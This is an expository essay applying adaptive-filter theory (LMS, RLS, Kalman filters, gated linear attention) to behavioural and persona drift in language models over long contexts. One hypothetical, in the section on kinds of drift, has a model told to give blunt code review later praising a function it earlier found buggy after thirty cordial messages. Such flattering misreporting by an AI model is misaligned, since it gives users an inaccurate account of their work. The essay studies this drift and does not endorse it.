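# Adaptive filtering theory and behavioural drift in language models over long contexts

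## In-context learning, behavioural drift and adaptive filters

An adaptive filter is an algorithm that estimates a changing quantity from a stream of data. After each observation, it updates its estimate in proportion to its prediction error. Engineers have used adaptive filters since the 1960s in telephone circuits, modems and satellite links. A well-developed theory describes how fast a filter adjusts, how much it discounts old data and when it becomes unstable.

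Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also process a stream of input, in their case text. What a model writes depends on the text that came before, and over a long conversation its behaviour can drift from the character its developer trained. If the model treats accumulated text roughly as a filter treats an accumulating signal, filter theory should predict this drift. It is an open question whether it does. The argument that it does rests on four premises, each of which could fail independently.

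### How a language model processes a conversation

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, such as a common word or part of a rare one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout.

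The context window is all the text that the model can draw on while it writes, including the reply in progress. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text used to train the model. Current windows can hold several long novels. Anthropic's newest models accept up to a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000. The window usually starts with a system prompt, the instructions in which a chatbot's operator sets its task, tone and limits. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order.

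Nearly all these models are transformers, networks that use earlier text through a weighted lookup called attention. The network computes three vectors (lists of numbers) from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the match scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. Suppose a user mentions early on that her dog's name is Biscuit and asks for the name 50,000 tokens later. The query at the end can match the key near "Biscuit", which then gets most of the weight despite the distance. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes these comparisons as the way the network retrieves relevant vectors from the context.

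Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the result to an author who can write many characters. Post-training then favours one character, the Assistant. This stage may include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*). The Assistant's usual conduct is the model's prior, meaning how the model tends to behave before the context provides any evidence.

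Text in the context can still change what the model does. If a prompt lists the pairs 3 and 7, 5 and 11, and 10 and 21, then gives the number 8, a capable model answers 17, following the pattern of doubling a number and adding one. In-context learning is this kind of change in a model's predictions, caused by text in its context while its trained weights stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, treats the examples in a prompt as temporary training data, and only the network's internal activations change as it processes them. The number pairs are deliberate examples, but an ordinary conversation also contains dozens of examples of how the Assistant in that conversation talks.

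### An adaptive filter on a telephone line

Long-distance telephone calls often had echo. *An Adaptive Echo Canceller* (1967) traces it to the hybrid, a device that joins a four-wire link to a two-wire link and leaks some of the speaker's voice into the return path. The echo averaged about 15 decibels weaker than the speech, roughly a thirtieth of its power, but in extreme cases it was only 6 decibels weaker, a quarter of its power. It would have seriously impaired conversation over satellite links, where round trips take hundreds of milliseconds. The existing remedy was a voice-operated switch that cut or weakened the return path, but it also chopped up the other person's speech when both people talked at once.

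Sondhi and Presti (1966), in *A Self-Adaptive Echo Canceller*, described a device that leaves the return path open and subtracts the echo. The device predicts the echo by passing the outgoing speech through its current estimate of the echo path. It subtracts this prediction from the returning signal, and the remainder is the error. It continuously uses the error to correct its estimate, so it can follow changes during a call, such as someone connecting an extension phone.

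Suppose the line returns 30 percent of the speech and the canceller's estimate is 20 percent. A speech sample of 10 units gives a predicted echo of 2 and an actual echo of 3. The error of 1 unit implies that the estimate is 10 percentage points too low. A canceller that closes half the gap each time moves to 25 percent, then 27.5, then 28.75. The fraction of the latest error that it corrects, here one half, is its gain, also called the step size and written μ. A gain of 1 would reach 30 percent in a single step on a silent line, but on a noisy line it would copy the noise into the estimate. Designers of real cancellers face the same trade-off. *Double-talk robust fast converging algorithms for network echo cancellation* (2000) states that faster convergence generally brings higher sensitivity to disturbances, especially double-talk, when both people speak at once.

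Double-talk is awkward because it produces a large error even though the echo path hasn't changed, and a change in the path produces a large error too. Bershad and Tourneret (2006), in *Echo Cancellation*, want the canceller to freeze its estimate during double-talk and adapt quickly when the path changes. They derive a statistical test because the control logic often has trouble distinguishing the echo from the other speaker. A surprising message in a long chat raises a similar problem, since it may reflect a lasting change in what the user needs or a passing disturbance.

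The best-known correction rule for these devices, least mean squares (LMS), came out of early research on neural networks. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published it in 1960 as a way to train Adaline, a single artificial neuron. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, recall that the Stanford group moved to adaptive filtering after failing to find learning rules for networks with several adaptive layers. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, discuss LMS alongside other adaptive filtering methods, including recursive least squares and the Kalman filter. Recursive least squares discounts old data exponentially and has roots in the work of Gauss, while the Kalman filter also uses a model of how the target moves. The shared ancestry is suggestive, but it isn't evidence about chatbots. Unlike Widrow and Hoff's rule, in-context learning doesn't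 change a network's weights.

### Three things called drift

People use the word "drift" when the true target moves, when the input changes and the system responds correctly, and when the estimate moves although the target is fixed, which is the only malfunction of the three.

In an example of the moving target, a user asks for dinner ideas and says that anything goes. Ten messages later, he mentions that his daughter, who eats with him, has just learned that she has coeliac disease, and he asks again for a pasta dish. The same request now needs a different answer, so a model that repeated its first suggestion would be at fault. This corresponds to the extension phone in the telephone-line example. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change real drift, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines as a change in p(y|X), the probability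 of an output y given an input X.

The estimate can move even when its target stays fixed. For example, a system prompt might ask for blunt code review, and in the first exchange the model points out that a function fails on empty input. Thirty cordial messages later, the user pastes in the same function and the model calls it excellent. The instruction and the bug have not changed, but something in the accumulated text has shifted the model's behaviour, much as double-talk can spoil an echo canceller's good estimate of an unchanged path.

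A change in the input is a different case again. Suppose a user spends an hour on spreadsheet formulas and then writes that her father died this morning, and the model's replies turn from brisk to gentle. This requires no change in any estimate, since one fixed policy gives different replies to different messages. Likewise, when a caller raises her voice, the echo and the canceller's prediction of it grow together, so there is nothing to correct. The machine-learning term is virtual drift, a change in P(X) that leaves P(y|X) unchanged. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a weather model that begins to receive winter data. In a chat, one can test for this by sending the last message in a fresh conversation under the same system prompt. If the reply is just as gentle, the change in tone did not depend on the hour of spreadsheets.

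Real and virtual drift can occur together, and in a chat the distinction between them depends partly on definitions, because the news about the daughter's diagnosis is itself input. An analyst therefore has to specify the target before calling anything an error. Both terms describe changes in the data, so they don't cover the case of the code reviewer, where the learner changes.

Research on language models mostly defines drift by what an observer can measure in the output. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as a gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as a progressive divergence from an assigned role. The code reviewer fits both definitions, and the model that answered the grieving user might too, if a researcher scored only tone. *Drift No More?* (Dongre,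 Rossi and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two cases. It studies context drift, the loss or corruption of relevant information in the context, and distinguishes this from alignment drift, a deviation from intended policies or values. Its measure compares the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger reference model that has the same conversation history, so a change that both models make does not count as drift. This accounts well for the changed input, provided the reference model is steady.

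### The argument from filters to drift

The hypothesis that filter theory can predict drift in the sense of a moving estimate depends on four premises:

1. Reading a context is a form of online estimation.
2. The estimator has a gain and a memory like those of classical filters.
3. Behavioural dispositions are among the things that it estimates.
4. In conversation, the model's outputs become its inputs.

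If all four hold, classical results on tracking, forgetting and instability should predict how fast a model's behaviour drifts, where it levels off and when it diverges.

"Online" in the first premise means processing one observation at a time, with no access to later ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* applies the word to language models in this sense because, by design, each token can use the tokens up to its own position and none after it. The claim that models estimate is stronger, since it implies that predictions should improve as consistent examples accumulate, roughly as error correction would improve them. Unlike LMS, which keeps only its latest estimate, a transformer can look up every earlier token. The premise would be doubtful if models merely copied the nearest matching example, or if they recognised a familiar task at once and gained nothing from further examples. It would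 also be doubtful if examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, because an estimator's result has to depend on the answers.

Some attention designs have an explicit forgetting factor, λ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of old evidence at each step. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) analyses such a design on a regression problem whose correct answer drifts from one example to the next. When λ is 0.99, the effective memory, 1/(1−λ), is about 100 observations. When λ is 1, old evidence is not discounted for its age. The paper uses a single λ to keep the mathematics tractable, though the design it simplifies computes a separate factor for each token from the data. Ordinary lookup attention has no explicit λ, so any steady forgetting would have to emerge from training. It would count against the premise if a message's influence depended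 mainly on its relevance, or on its place at the very start of the context, and hardly on its age. A λ that changed completely from task to task would be nearly as damaging, because the classical formulas need a stable value.

The third premise extends the argument from number puzzles to conduct. In the formal statement of the persona selection model, post-training produces a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation so far conditions that distribution further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly models examples in the context as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of a persona. The premise would fail if context could teach a model facts and formats but left its honesty, tone and refusals unchanged from post-training. It would also fail if behaviour depended only on the latest message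 and reverted as soon as the subject changed, because the effects of earlier messages would not accumulate.

The fourth premise is true by construction in an ordinary chat, because each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Engineers call this a closed loop. The contents of the loop vary. By default, Anthropic keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context for some models and removes it for others, and near the limit of the window, compaction can replace old turns with a summary. *Echo cancellation*, a chapter in Aalto University's textbook, describes the acoustic version of such a loop. If each pass weakens the sound, the feedback dies away, but if each pass amplifies it, the sound grows until it reaches the physical limit of the hardware. Whether anything similar happens in text depends on how heavily a model relies on its own words as evidence of how to continue. An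 experimenter could test this by replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the later behaviour stayed the same, the loop would exist but have no effect on that behaviour.

Even if all four premises held, the theorems wouldn't fully apply to language models. The basic guarantee for LMS, as Peng and Vidal state it, assumes that one true linear model explains every sample and that the samples are statistically alike, and a conversation satisfies neither condition. At most, filter theory can provide the shape of a curve and a few quantities to measure. Experiments have to show whether real models follow the curve.

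A rival explanation of drift does not treat the model as an estimator. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a hypothesis from Li and colleagues (2024) that attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows and the prompt becomes less relevant relative to everything else. On this account, the length of the conversation is enough to cause drift, whereas on the filter account its content matters more. Text that exemplifies a trait should pull the model towards that trait, while the same number of tokens of irrelevant padding should do little beyond letting the system prompt's influence fade, if the model forgets. Researchers can therefore test the two accounts by comparing conversations of equal length but different content.

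## How an adaptive filter tracks a moving target

An adaptive filter's estimate of a moving target lags because it still depends on old data, and jitters because every new observation contains noise. As in the echo canceller, raising the gain reduces the lag but increases the jitter. A well-tuned filter responds to new evidence at the speed that best balances these two errors.

### Three rules for updating an estimate

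The classical filters estimate the weights, w, in a linear model, and these weights are the target. At each step the filter receives a list of inputs, x, and an output, y, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. In an echo canceller, x contains the most recent outgoing speech, y is the returning signal and w describes the echo path. In *Adaptive Filters*, Nascimento and Silva (2014) simulate a hands-free car phone whose echo path has 256 weights, enough to cover 32 milliseconds of sound.

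Least mean squares (LMS), recursive least squares (RLS) and the Kalman filter all correct the weights in proportion to the prediction error, e = y − x·w. They differ in how they compute the size and direction of the correction.

Ideally, a filter would minimise the average squared error over all the data it will ever meet, but it can't compute that average in advance. LMS uses the squared error on the latest sample instead, and moves the weights a short way down its slope. The slope of e² with respect to w is −2ex, so with the factor of 2 absorbed into μ the update is

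w ← w + μex

Suppose the two inputs are 3 and 1, the prediction is 2 units too low, and μ is 0.05. The weights rise by 0.3 and 0.1, so the weight on the larger input changes more. On the same inputs, the prediction would be 1 unit higher, which closes half the gap. LMS stores only the weights, but Nascimento and Silva explain that it still averages implicitly when μ is small, because the weights hardly change while many small corrections add up.

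Peng and Vidal derive the same rule from a different starting point. Among all the weights that would reduce the latest error by a set fraction, LMS selects those closest to the current weights. Each update therefore fits the new sample while disturbing what the filter has already learned as little as possible.

RLS takes the whole past into account. At each step it finds the weights that minimise a discounted sum of squared errors,

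e²(now) + λe²(one step ago) + λ²e²(two steps ago) + …

where λ is the forgetting factor and a single set of weights has to account for all the samples. RLS doesn't need to keep the old samples. It stores the weights and a square matrix P, which summarises how precisely the past inputs have determined each combination of weights. Its update is

k = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + ke

P ← (P − kxᵀP) / λ

The vector k plays the same role as μx in LMS, but P adjusts it to account for the information from earlier inputs. This adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic. By Nascimento and Silva's count, a filter with M weights needs 2M + 1 multiplications per sample under LMS and M² + 5M + 1 under RLS. For the car phone, these come to 513 and 66,817.

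The Kalman filter minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, given the size of the target's movements and of the noise. Tracking a room's temperature is a simple example, with one weight and an input that always equals 1. Suppose the temperature changes randomly by about 0.1 degrees each minute, and a sensor gives one reading a minute that is typically wrong by 1 degree. Variance is the average squared deviation, so the temperature's steps have variance Q = 0.01 and the sensor's noise has variance R = 1.

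The Kalman filter stores its estimate m and the variance P of the error in that estimate. Before each reading it adds Q to P, because the temperature may have moved. It then computes the gain K, updates the estimate and reduces the variance:

K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

m ← m + K(y − m)

P ← (1 − K)(P + Q)

The gain K is the estimate's share of the total uncertainty. If the estimate is much less certain than the sensor, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves most of the way to the reading. If the estimate's uncertainty P starts at 1, the gain is 0.50 at the first reading, 0.34 at the second and 0.26 at the third, and it settles at about 0.095. None of these numbers depends on the readings. A surprising reading moves the estimate further because the error is larger, but it doesn't change the fraction of the error that the filter corrects.

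In this example, RLS differs from the Kalman filter only in that it divides P by λ instead of adding Q to P. Its gain settles at 1 − λ. In the long run, LMS with μ = 0.095, RLS with λ = 0.905 and the Kalman filter all treat the thermometer's readings the same way. Guo and Ljung (1995), in *Performance analysis of general tracking algorithms*, analyse the three methods as members of one family. The exact expressions for the methods' errors are complicated, so they derive simpler approximations that also cover the start-up period and whose inaccuracy can be calculated.

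### The largest stable gain

If the gain is too large, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. Suppose the temperature is constant, the sensor has no noise and the estimate starts 8 degrees too low. Each LMS update multiplies the error by 1 − μ. A gain of 0.5 halves the error each time, as in the echo canceller. With a gain of 1.5, the estimate is 4 degrees too high after one reading, then 2 too low, then 1 too high, so it still converges. With a gain of 2, it alternates between 8 too high and 8 too low indefinitely. With a gain of 2.5, it is 12 too high, then 18 too low, then 27 too high.

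The limit of 2 applies because the input is 1. For an input x, the correction μex changes the prediction by μex², so each update multiplies the error by 1 − μx². If the input were 2, a gain of 0.6 would multiply the error by −1.4 at each update, and the estimate would diverge.

When there are several inputs, their strength differs by direction, meaning by combination of inputs. The eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix measure the average power along a set of independent directions. LMS multiplies the average error along each direction by 1 minus μ times that direction's eigenvalue. The average error therefore vanishes in every direction if

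0 < μ < 2 / (largest eigenvalue)

Engineers call this convergence in the mean. Nascimento and Silva point out that it doesn't guarantee stability, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the average while both grow. Suppose x² is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is 1 and the limit on the gain is again 2. At a gain of 1.5, an update either leaves the error unchanged or multiplies it by −2. The average multiplier is −0.5, so the average error shrinks. But the squared error is multiplied by 1 or 4, an average of 2.5, so the average squared error grows.

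For Gaussian inputs, Nascimento and Silva derive a safer limit of 2 divided by three times the total input power. With a single input, this is a third of the limit for convergence in the mean. Many practical filters avoid the problem by dividing the gain by the power of the current input. This variant, normalised LMS, is stable for any μ between 0 and 2, whatever the input's statistics. All these limits concern overshoot, not the runaway that can occur when a filter's output returns as its input.

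### The trade-off between lag and noise

Well below the stability limit, the choice of gain depends on how fast the target moves and how noisy the observations are. In *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) separated two errors. Faster adaptation puts more noise into the weights, and the filter's lag adds error when the target moves.

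The thermometer shows how large each part is. Let d be the true temperature minus the estimate, just after an update. Before the next reading, the temperature moves by a random step q, which makes the gap d + q. The reading contains noise v. The update closes a fraction μ of the gap but also adds μv to the estimate, so the new gap is

d(new) = (1 − μ)(d + q) − μv

The three random quantities d, q and v are independent, so their variances add. Once the filter has settled, the variance of d, again written P, is the same before and after an update:

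P = (1 − μ)²(P + Q) + μ²R

Solving for P gives the steady error variance:

P = [(1 − μ)²Q + μ²R] / [μ(2 − μ)]

For small μ this is approximately Q/(2μ) + μR/2. The first term is the lag, which shrinks as the gain μ rises, and the second is the noise, which grows with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at μ = √(Q/R). For the thermometer that is √0.01, or 0.1.

| Gain μ | Error variance from lag | Error variance from noise | Total |
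|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.34 |

At a gain of 0.01 the estimate is smooth but usually out of date, and at 0.5 it mostly follows the sensor's noise. At 0.1 the typical error is about 0.3 degrees, compared with one degree for a single reading. The exact optimum is the Kalman filter's steady gain of 0.095, but halving or doubling the gain from 0.1 raises the error variance by only about a quarter to a third. If training gave language models something like a gain, we should therefore expect it to be at best close to the optimum for typical text, because tuning it exactly would help little.

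Nascimento and Silva give the corresponding formula for LMS with many weights. They measure the error just before each update, which adds exactly Q in the thermometer's case. They tested the formula by simulating a filter that identified a target whose weights followed a random walk. The formula predicted a best gain of 0.051, close to the best gain they measured by averaging 100 runs at each setting.

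The best gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so it should change when the noise does. If a sensor fault makes the typical error ten times larger, R rises to 100. The best gain then falls to about 0.01 and gives an error variance of about 1.0. Keeping the gain at 0.1 would give an error variance of 5.3. This is why echo cancellers freeze their estimates during double-talk, when the other person's voice acts as noise and is usually louder than the echo.

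Even at the best gain, the error never reaches zero, however long the filter runs, because the target keeps moving. The same limit applies to continual learning, in which a system has to keep learning as its environment changes. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) contrast this with learning from a fixed source, where the shortfall relative to perfect knowledge eventually vanishes. They describe the tension between keeping old information and taking in new information as the stability–plasticity dilemma, and argue that forgetting information that will never be relevant again does no harm. In the thermometer example, yesterday's temperature is not worth remembering once the room's temperature has changed.

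### Effective memory and sudden jumps

The gain also determines how far back the filter's memory reaches. Applying the LMS update repeatedly to the thermometer makes the estimate a weighted average of all past readings. The latest has weight μ, the one before it μ(1 − μ), the one before that μ(1 − μ)², and so on. A constant gain is thus the same as exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − μ. Relative to the latest reading's weight, the weights are 1, λ, λ² and so on, and they add up to 1/(1 − λ), the effective memory. A gain of 0.1 gives an effective memory of ten readings.

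A reading's influence fades gradually with age, with no cut-off. With a gain of 0.1, readings more than ten minutes old still make up 35 percent of the estimate, and those more than half an hour old make up 4 percent. These older readings help suppress noise, and the estimate is as steady as a plain average of 19 readings. If λ is exactly 1, the gain of RLS falls through 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 towards zero. This is ideal for a target that never moves, but after a thousand readings the filter barely responds to new readings.

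Suppose someone opens a window and the temperature drops by 5 degrees within a minute. On average, each update multiplies the resulting error by 1 − μ. With a gain of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 minutes and falls to a tenth in 22. Falling to a tenth takes nearly four hours with a gain of 0.01 and four minutes with a gain of 0.5. The gain that suits slow wandering is therefore too low for a sudden jump. The Kalman filter has the same weakness if its Q describes only the slow wandering, because its gain doesn't depend on the readings.

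If a language model behaved like a filter with a fixed gain and the text of a conversation abruptly began to support a different behaviour, each further message of equal weight should close the same fraction of the remaining gap. A model that switched completely at the first new message, or did not change for many messages and then switched at once, would not fit this pattern.

France's first COVID-19 lockdown, in March 2020, was a jump of this kind. It changed national electricity demand within days, and forecasting models trained on years of earlier data made large errors. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) corrected seven existing forecasts with 16 RLS filters run in parallel. Fifteen had effective memories ranging from 20 to 5,000 days, and one had no forgetting. They then combined the original and corrected forecasts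 using a rule that gave more weight to those that had recently done well. From January 2019 to January 2021, the root mean square error was 34.7 percent lower than when the same rule combined only the seven original forecasts. This figure measures the benefit of adding all the corrections together, so it doesn't show how much came from using several memories.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of the trade-off that doesn't require the target to follow a random walk. They compare an RLS filter with the best sequence of weights chosen with hindsight. Their bound on the filter's extra squared error has two main terms. The first is proportional to the number of weights times the number of observations, divided by the effective memory. The second is proportional to the effective memory times the total distance that the best weights travel, whether they drift or jump. According to this bound,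 the best memory balances the two terms and halves when the target travels four times as far. The best memory is hard to choose because nobody knows this distance in advance.

### Why faster learning need not mean better tracking

RLS usually converges on a fixed target much faster than LMS, especially when its inputs are correlated. Nascimento and Silva simulated a target with two weights, whose inputs were successive samples of a signal with a correlation of 0.8. The sum of two such samples varies much more than their difference, so the input covariance has an eigenvalue of 5 along the sum and about 0.56 along the difference. At the gain they used, 0.01, LMS halves its error in about 14 steps along the sum and about 124 along the difference. RLS, with a λ of 0.99, converged much faster. In another of their simulations, with 15 weights, they tuned the filters to reach the same final error,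 and RLS again converged faster.

RLS gains most of this advantage at the start, because it begins with a large P and so its first few observations have a large effect, just as the Kalman filter's gain began at 0.50 in the thermometer example. Once RLS has settled, its speed depends on λ. If the two-weight target jumped at that point, RLS would need about 69 steps to halve its error along either the sum or the difference. That is still faster than LMS along the difference, but about five times slower along the sum.

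Whether LMS or RLS tracks better depends on the directions in which the target moves most. Each direction has its own best gain, which rises with both the target's movement and the input power in that direction. LMS adapts faster where the input is strong, which is right if the target also moves most in those directions. RLS adapts equally fast in all directions, which is right if the target moves most where the input is weak. For the two-weight signal, with both filters at their best settings, Nascimento and Silva's formula gives RLS 28 percent more excess squared error than LMS if the target's movement is proportional to the input power, and 40 percent less if the movement is inversely proportional. In a simulation with five weights, they changed the pattern of movement every 70,000 steps, and the better filter changed from LMS to RLS as the theory predicts.

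Eweda (1994), in *Comparison of RLS, LMS, and sign algorithms for tracking randomly time-varying channels*, found that the lowest errors LMS and RLS can reach are equal if the input has the same power in every direction, or if the individual weights fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Outside these and one closely related case, either method can have the lower error. Eweda also found that the setting that gives the best predictions differs from the one that gives the most accurate weights. A filter can predict well with inaccurate weights if the errors lie in directions where the input is weak.

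How fast a language model learns at the start of a context is therefore poor evidence of how fast later text will change its behaviour. A model might pick up a task from three examples and still be slow to change its behaviour after three hundred, or it might adapt quickly throughout, so an experiment has to measure the speed of adaptation both early and late in the context.

### Assumptions behind the results

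The tracking results depend on several assumptions:

- The model is linear in its parameters. The inputs themselves can enter in complicated ways. For example, y = ax + bx² qualifies, because y is a weighted sum of x and x². A target that flips between two incompatible rules doesn't fit, since a filter would pass through mixtures of the two that are never correct.
- The filter doesn't cause its own inputs. The derivations treat the inputs as independent of the noise and of the target's movement, which fails if the filter's past outputs determine what it sees next.
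- The noise averages zero and has a known, steady variance, or at least stays within known bounds. The lag and noise formula needs the variance, whereas the bound from Wang and colleagues needs limits on the size of the data and of the filter's weights.
- The inputs keep varying in every direction. If two inputs always rise and fall together, the data can't show how much each contributes.
- Successive inputs are independent of each other, and the target moves in independent steps of a steady typical size.

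Real filters routinely violate the assumption that successive inputs are independent. In the car phone's canceller, 255 of the 256 inputs at each step are the previous step's inputs shifted by one place. Nascimento and Silva still find that the simple formulas are usually accurate at the small gains engineers use, and that they matched simulations with correlated inputs.

Rare, very large errors are harder to handle, because LMS corrects in proportion to the error and one extreme reading can spoil the estimate. The sign algorithm limits the damage by using only the direction of the error. Eweda calculated that, for Gaussian input data, the sign algorithm's squared error at its best setting is 1 decibel, or about 26 percent, higher than that of LMS. If a language model also limited its response to any single message, its gain would look smaller for extreme messages than for mild ones, and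 a single gain value couldn't describe its response to both.

The random walk is also a special case, since it lets the target wander arbitrarily far from where it started, whereas many quantities tend to return to a usual value. Suppose a thermostat removes a tenth of the room's deviation from 20 degrees each minute, while random steps of the same size as before continue to disturb it. Then 90 percent of the deviation carries over each minute, so the autoregressive coefficient ρ is 0.9, compared with 1 for a random walk. The Kalman filter now moves its estimate a tenth of the way back towards 20 degrees before each reading, and its steady gain falls from 0.095 to about 0.043. If a language model's predictions assumed that a speaker's manner returns to normal in this way, the model would respond less to each unusual message and would drift back towards its prior when the unusual messages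 stopped.

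## Whether in-context learning works like an adaptive filter

Some attention layers update a stored estimate by the LMS rule as they process the context, so they perform online estimation by design. Several large language models released since 2025 contain such layers. The evidence that standard attention layers also perform online estimation is weaker. It comes mostly from small networks that were trained on regression problems and make predictions similar to those of gradient descent or a Kalman filter.

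### A gradient step inside an attention layer

LMS takes a step of gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, after every sample. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of linear attention can perform one such step on a whole set of examples in the context. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out softmax, so the scores multiply the values directly and can be negative.

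Suppose a context pairs the inputs 1, 2 and −1 with the outputs 2, 4 and −2, and the task is to predict the output for the input 3. A linear model with a single weight w that starts at zero predicts 0 for every example. Gradient descent on the squared error then changes w in proportion to the sum of each input times its output, which is 2 + 8 + 2 = 12. A step of one sixth of this sum sets w to 2, so the model predicts 6.

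An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing w. Let the inputs be the keys, the outputs the values and the number 3 the query. The match scores are 3, 6 and −3. Multiplied by the values they give 6, 24 and 6, which add up to 36, and a sixth of that is 6. The two calculations agree because the order of multiplication doesn't matter:

Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q) = (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·q

The left side is linear attention for a query q. The right side applies to q the weights reached by one gradient step from zero. It omits the step size, which the layer's trained matrices supply. If the starting weights are not zero, the layer replaces each example's output with the prediction error under those weights.

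This construction shows only that suitable matrices exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples of ten inputs each, and compared it with one gradient step of the best size. The two had the same average error on 10,000 new tasks. The trained matrices also matched the constructed ones closely enough that averaging the two sets, after a simple rescaling, left the error unchanged. With inputs larger than any in training, both methods got worse to the same degree. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain the match by showing that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step on such tasks.

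Networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps to even out strong and weak input directions. Because text doesn't put each input and its output in one token, the researchers also trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and outputs. Its first layer appeared to copy each output next to its input, and the network then performed as well as one gradient step.

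LMS updates its weights between samples, so each error reflects what the filter has already learned, whereas one such linear attention layer measures every error against the same starting weights. The order of the examples therefore has no effect, so the layer can learn from examples but can't track a change. The sum also keeps growing with the context, so the layer's response doesn't level off. If the three examples above appeared twice, a layer with the same step size would set w to 4 and output 12, while LMS would stay at 2 because the error there is zero.

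### Forgetting in a gated layer

A decay factor removes both limitations. Gated linear attention keeps the running sum in a matrix S and multiplies it by λ before adding each new example, with key k and value v:

S ← λS + vkᵀ

output = Sq

Old evidence therefore fades exponentially, as in RLS, and the total contribution of a repeated example is at most 1/(1−λ) times that of a single copy. The layer isn't a full RLS filter, though, because it uses a fixed adjustment from training, while RLS continually adjusts for how strongly past inputs varied in each direction.

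Qin and colleagues tested the design on a drifting target. Each example has ten inputs, and its output is their weighted sum. Between examples, each weight shrinks to a fraction ρ of its value and gains random noise with variance 0.01. After 100 examples, the layer has to predict the next output. When ρ is 0.8, about 11 percent of a weight's value remains after ten steps, so an example from the start of the context carries almost no information about the current target.

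For each fixed λ, Qin and colleagues prove that idealised training from a suitable start reaches the best possible settings of the attention matrices, and they derive the exact error that remains. Approximations of this error suggest that it is lowest for some λ below 1, and their simulations with ten million training tasks are consistent with this. They also tested a layer trained with λ = 0.9 on contexts of 10, 50 and 100 examples with different rates of drift, and found that the choice of λ at test time still mattered.

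Their error formula also gives the best λ. With ten independent inputs of unit variance, it is about 0.74 when ρ is 0.8 and about 0.90 when ρ is 0.95, corresponding to effective memories of roughly four and ten examples. As the number of inputs grows, the best λ approaches ρ. The best memory is therefore longer when the target changes more slowly, as classical tracking theory predicts.

In further simulations at ρ = 0.95, adding layers lowered both training and test error. Qin and colleagues suggest that stacked layers act as filters with different timescales, some following quick fluctuations and others slow trends. They haven't proved this, and the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that extra layers perform extra gradient steps on the same data, as they did in von Oswald and colleagues' networks. Those steps would also reduce the error.

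The last two experiments used language. Qin and colleagues took the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters, and replaced its softmax attention with either linear or gated linear attention. They fine-tuned both versions to label sentences as positive or negative, with 20 labelled examples in each prompt. With λ = 0.9, the gated version was clearly more accurate than the linear one, and more confident in its correct answers. It also did better on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

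These results are weak evidence about tracking, because the meaning of "positive" doesn't drift from one example to the next, so the task gives no reason to discount old examples. If λ applies at every token, as it does in the equations, a value of 0.9 gives each layer an effective memory of ten tokens, which is shorter than many sentences. The gate may have helped the model process nearby words rather than weigh earlier examples.

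### An unequal contest with LMS and RLS

Qin and colleagues also report that their gated layer had lower errors than LMS and RLS on the drifting task, and attribute this to the layer's greater flexibility. But they chose the layer's best λ for each ρ, while fixing the gain of LMS at 0.01 and the forgetting factor of RLS at 0.98. These settings give LMS and RLS effective memories of about 100 and 50 examples, which is far too long for a target that changes within ten examples.

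A useful baseline is the error from always predicting zero. For inputs of unit variance, this is the mean squared output, which settles at 10 × 0.01/(1 − ρ²). In the table, the LMS and RLS errors are as reported. The first and last columns of errors are calculated, the last from Qin and colleagues' formula for a long context.

| ρ | Always predicting zero | LMS, gain 0.01 | RLS, λ = 0.98 | Gated layer, best λ |
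|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.925 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
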